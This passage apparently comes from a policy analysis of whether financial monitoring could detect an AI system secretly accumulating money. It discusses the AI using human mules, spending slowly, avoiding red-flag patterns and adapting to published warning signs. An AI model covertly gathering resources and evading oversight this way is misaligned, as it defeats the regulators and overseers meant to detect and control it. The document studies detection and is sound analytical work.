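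In all of FATF's scenarios, criminals use AI as a tool. Even its discussion of a future AI with broad, human-like abilities is about what criminals might do with it. None of the scenarios involves an AI system that earns lawful money for its own purposes. The same is apparently true of FATF's more recent warnings. According to the compliance company 21 Analytics, FATF's July 2026 update says AI agents may help thieves find and exploit weaknesses in crypto software.

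The horizon scan also lists warning signs that national FIUs have developed for AI-enabled fraud, citing alerts from FinCEN and Luxembourg's FIU. The signs include coordinated activity, rapid payments to new accounts, immediate withdrawals, and several parties using one device. An account that receives and holds $5,000 shows none of these signs unless it shares a device with other accounts or its activity is coordinated with theirs.

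Central banks have focused more on using AI to catch criminals than on how criminals might use it. In Project Hertha, BIS and the Bank of England note that generative AI can help criminals run impersonation scams and forge documents, but all the schemes they simulated were types of money laundering. They suggest testing similar methods on crypto networks, where an agent could hold money without a bank. Davidovic and Tourpe address the detection problem more directly, warning that agents may make it harder to determine where a payment originated and what the person behind it intended.

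AI safety researchers have focused on the companies that build agents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted the OpenAI investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety group. METR has since asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If one of those logs showed that an agent had opened a bank account, banks would have a lead that their own monitoring might miss.

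### The case for optimism

An AI system has to spend money to benefit from it. A single order for $1.2 million of computing power would link the accounts, whether the system gathered the money first or sent 240 payments to one seller, and the seller would have its own reasons to ask who was buying. This argument is strongest for large, urgent purchases. A system that spent slowly would reveal much less with each payment, and might benefit considerably from the money before anyone connected the accounts.

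In Hertha, pooled analysis helped most against networks spread over many banks, and BIS concluded from Aurora that looking at whole networks, rather than individuals, improves detection. A group of AI-run accounts that regularly moved money between banks would probably be easier to find in pooled data than in any single bank's records. These findings offer little reassurance about detecting accounts that rarely move money.

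Agents may also leave better records than human launderers do. An agent that uses a commercial service leaves logs with the service's operator, and x402 payments stay on a public ledger permanently. Investigators who found one account could use these records to look for others months later.

Relying on human mules is also a weakness for the system. If it used 240 mules, and each had an independent 1% chance of telling a bank or the police in a given year, there would be about a 91% chance that at least one would do so. That mule's bank would then have a specific suspicion, which it could share under Section 314(b) or the UK's 2023 Act if the facts pointed to a crime. Whether this exposed anyone else would depend on the links already described.

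### The case for doubt

There are no confirmed cases of AI systems secretly accumulating money, so a detection model would have no labelled examples to learn from. Without labelled cases, Hertha's models found only 6% of illicit accounts. Training on known laundering cases may not help much, because an AI agent that earns money lawfully and saves it may resemble an ordinary customer more than a launderer.

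Researchers could create examples by letting test agents manage real or simulated accounts. FATF lists testing with synthetic data on agents' behaviour as a possible defence. This would be a reasonable start, but a model would mainly learn the behaviour that the test's designers had thought of, as with the simulated laundering schemes.

The law is a more immediate obstacle. Section 314(a) requires credible evidence of money laundering or terrorist financing, COSMIC requires red flags, and Article 75 restricts pooling mainly to higher-risk customers. Lawful income held by real people does not fit any of these conditions. A government could decide that an AI system with secret funds is dangerous enough to justify new powers, but a search for such systems would have to cover everyone who uses an agent. Critics of TMNL objected to monitoring 35 million customers to find crime, and they would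 have a stronger case against monitoring on that scale to find something that may be rare and is not clearly illegal.

Human account holders also hide the AI from banks. If mules make the payments on their own phones, their instructions are in a messaging service, and the AI that wrote them runs on a cloud provider's machines. Bank data alone might show at best that some accounts behave alike, and an investigator who found a human organiser might reasonably not look for an AI.

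Finally, an AI system could change its behaviour as firms changed their methods. FATF warns that criminals may train models on ordinary customers' transactions to produce payments that look normal, and that AI could study published guidance on warning signs. Aurora, whose schemes lasted at most 14 days, did not test this kind of adaptation. Banks could also improve detection by retraining their models, but only if they learn which past alerts were right, and they may never find out when they know of no victim.
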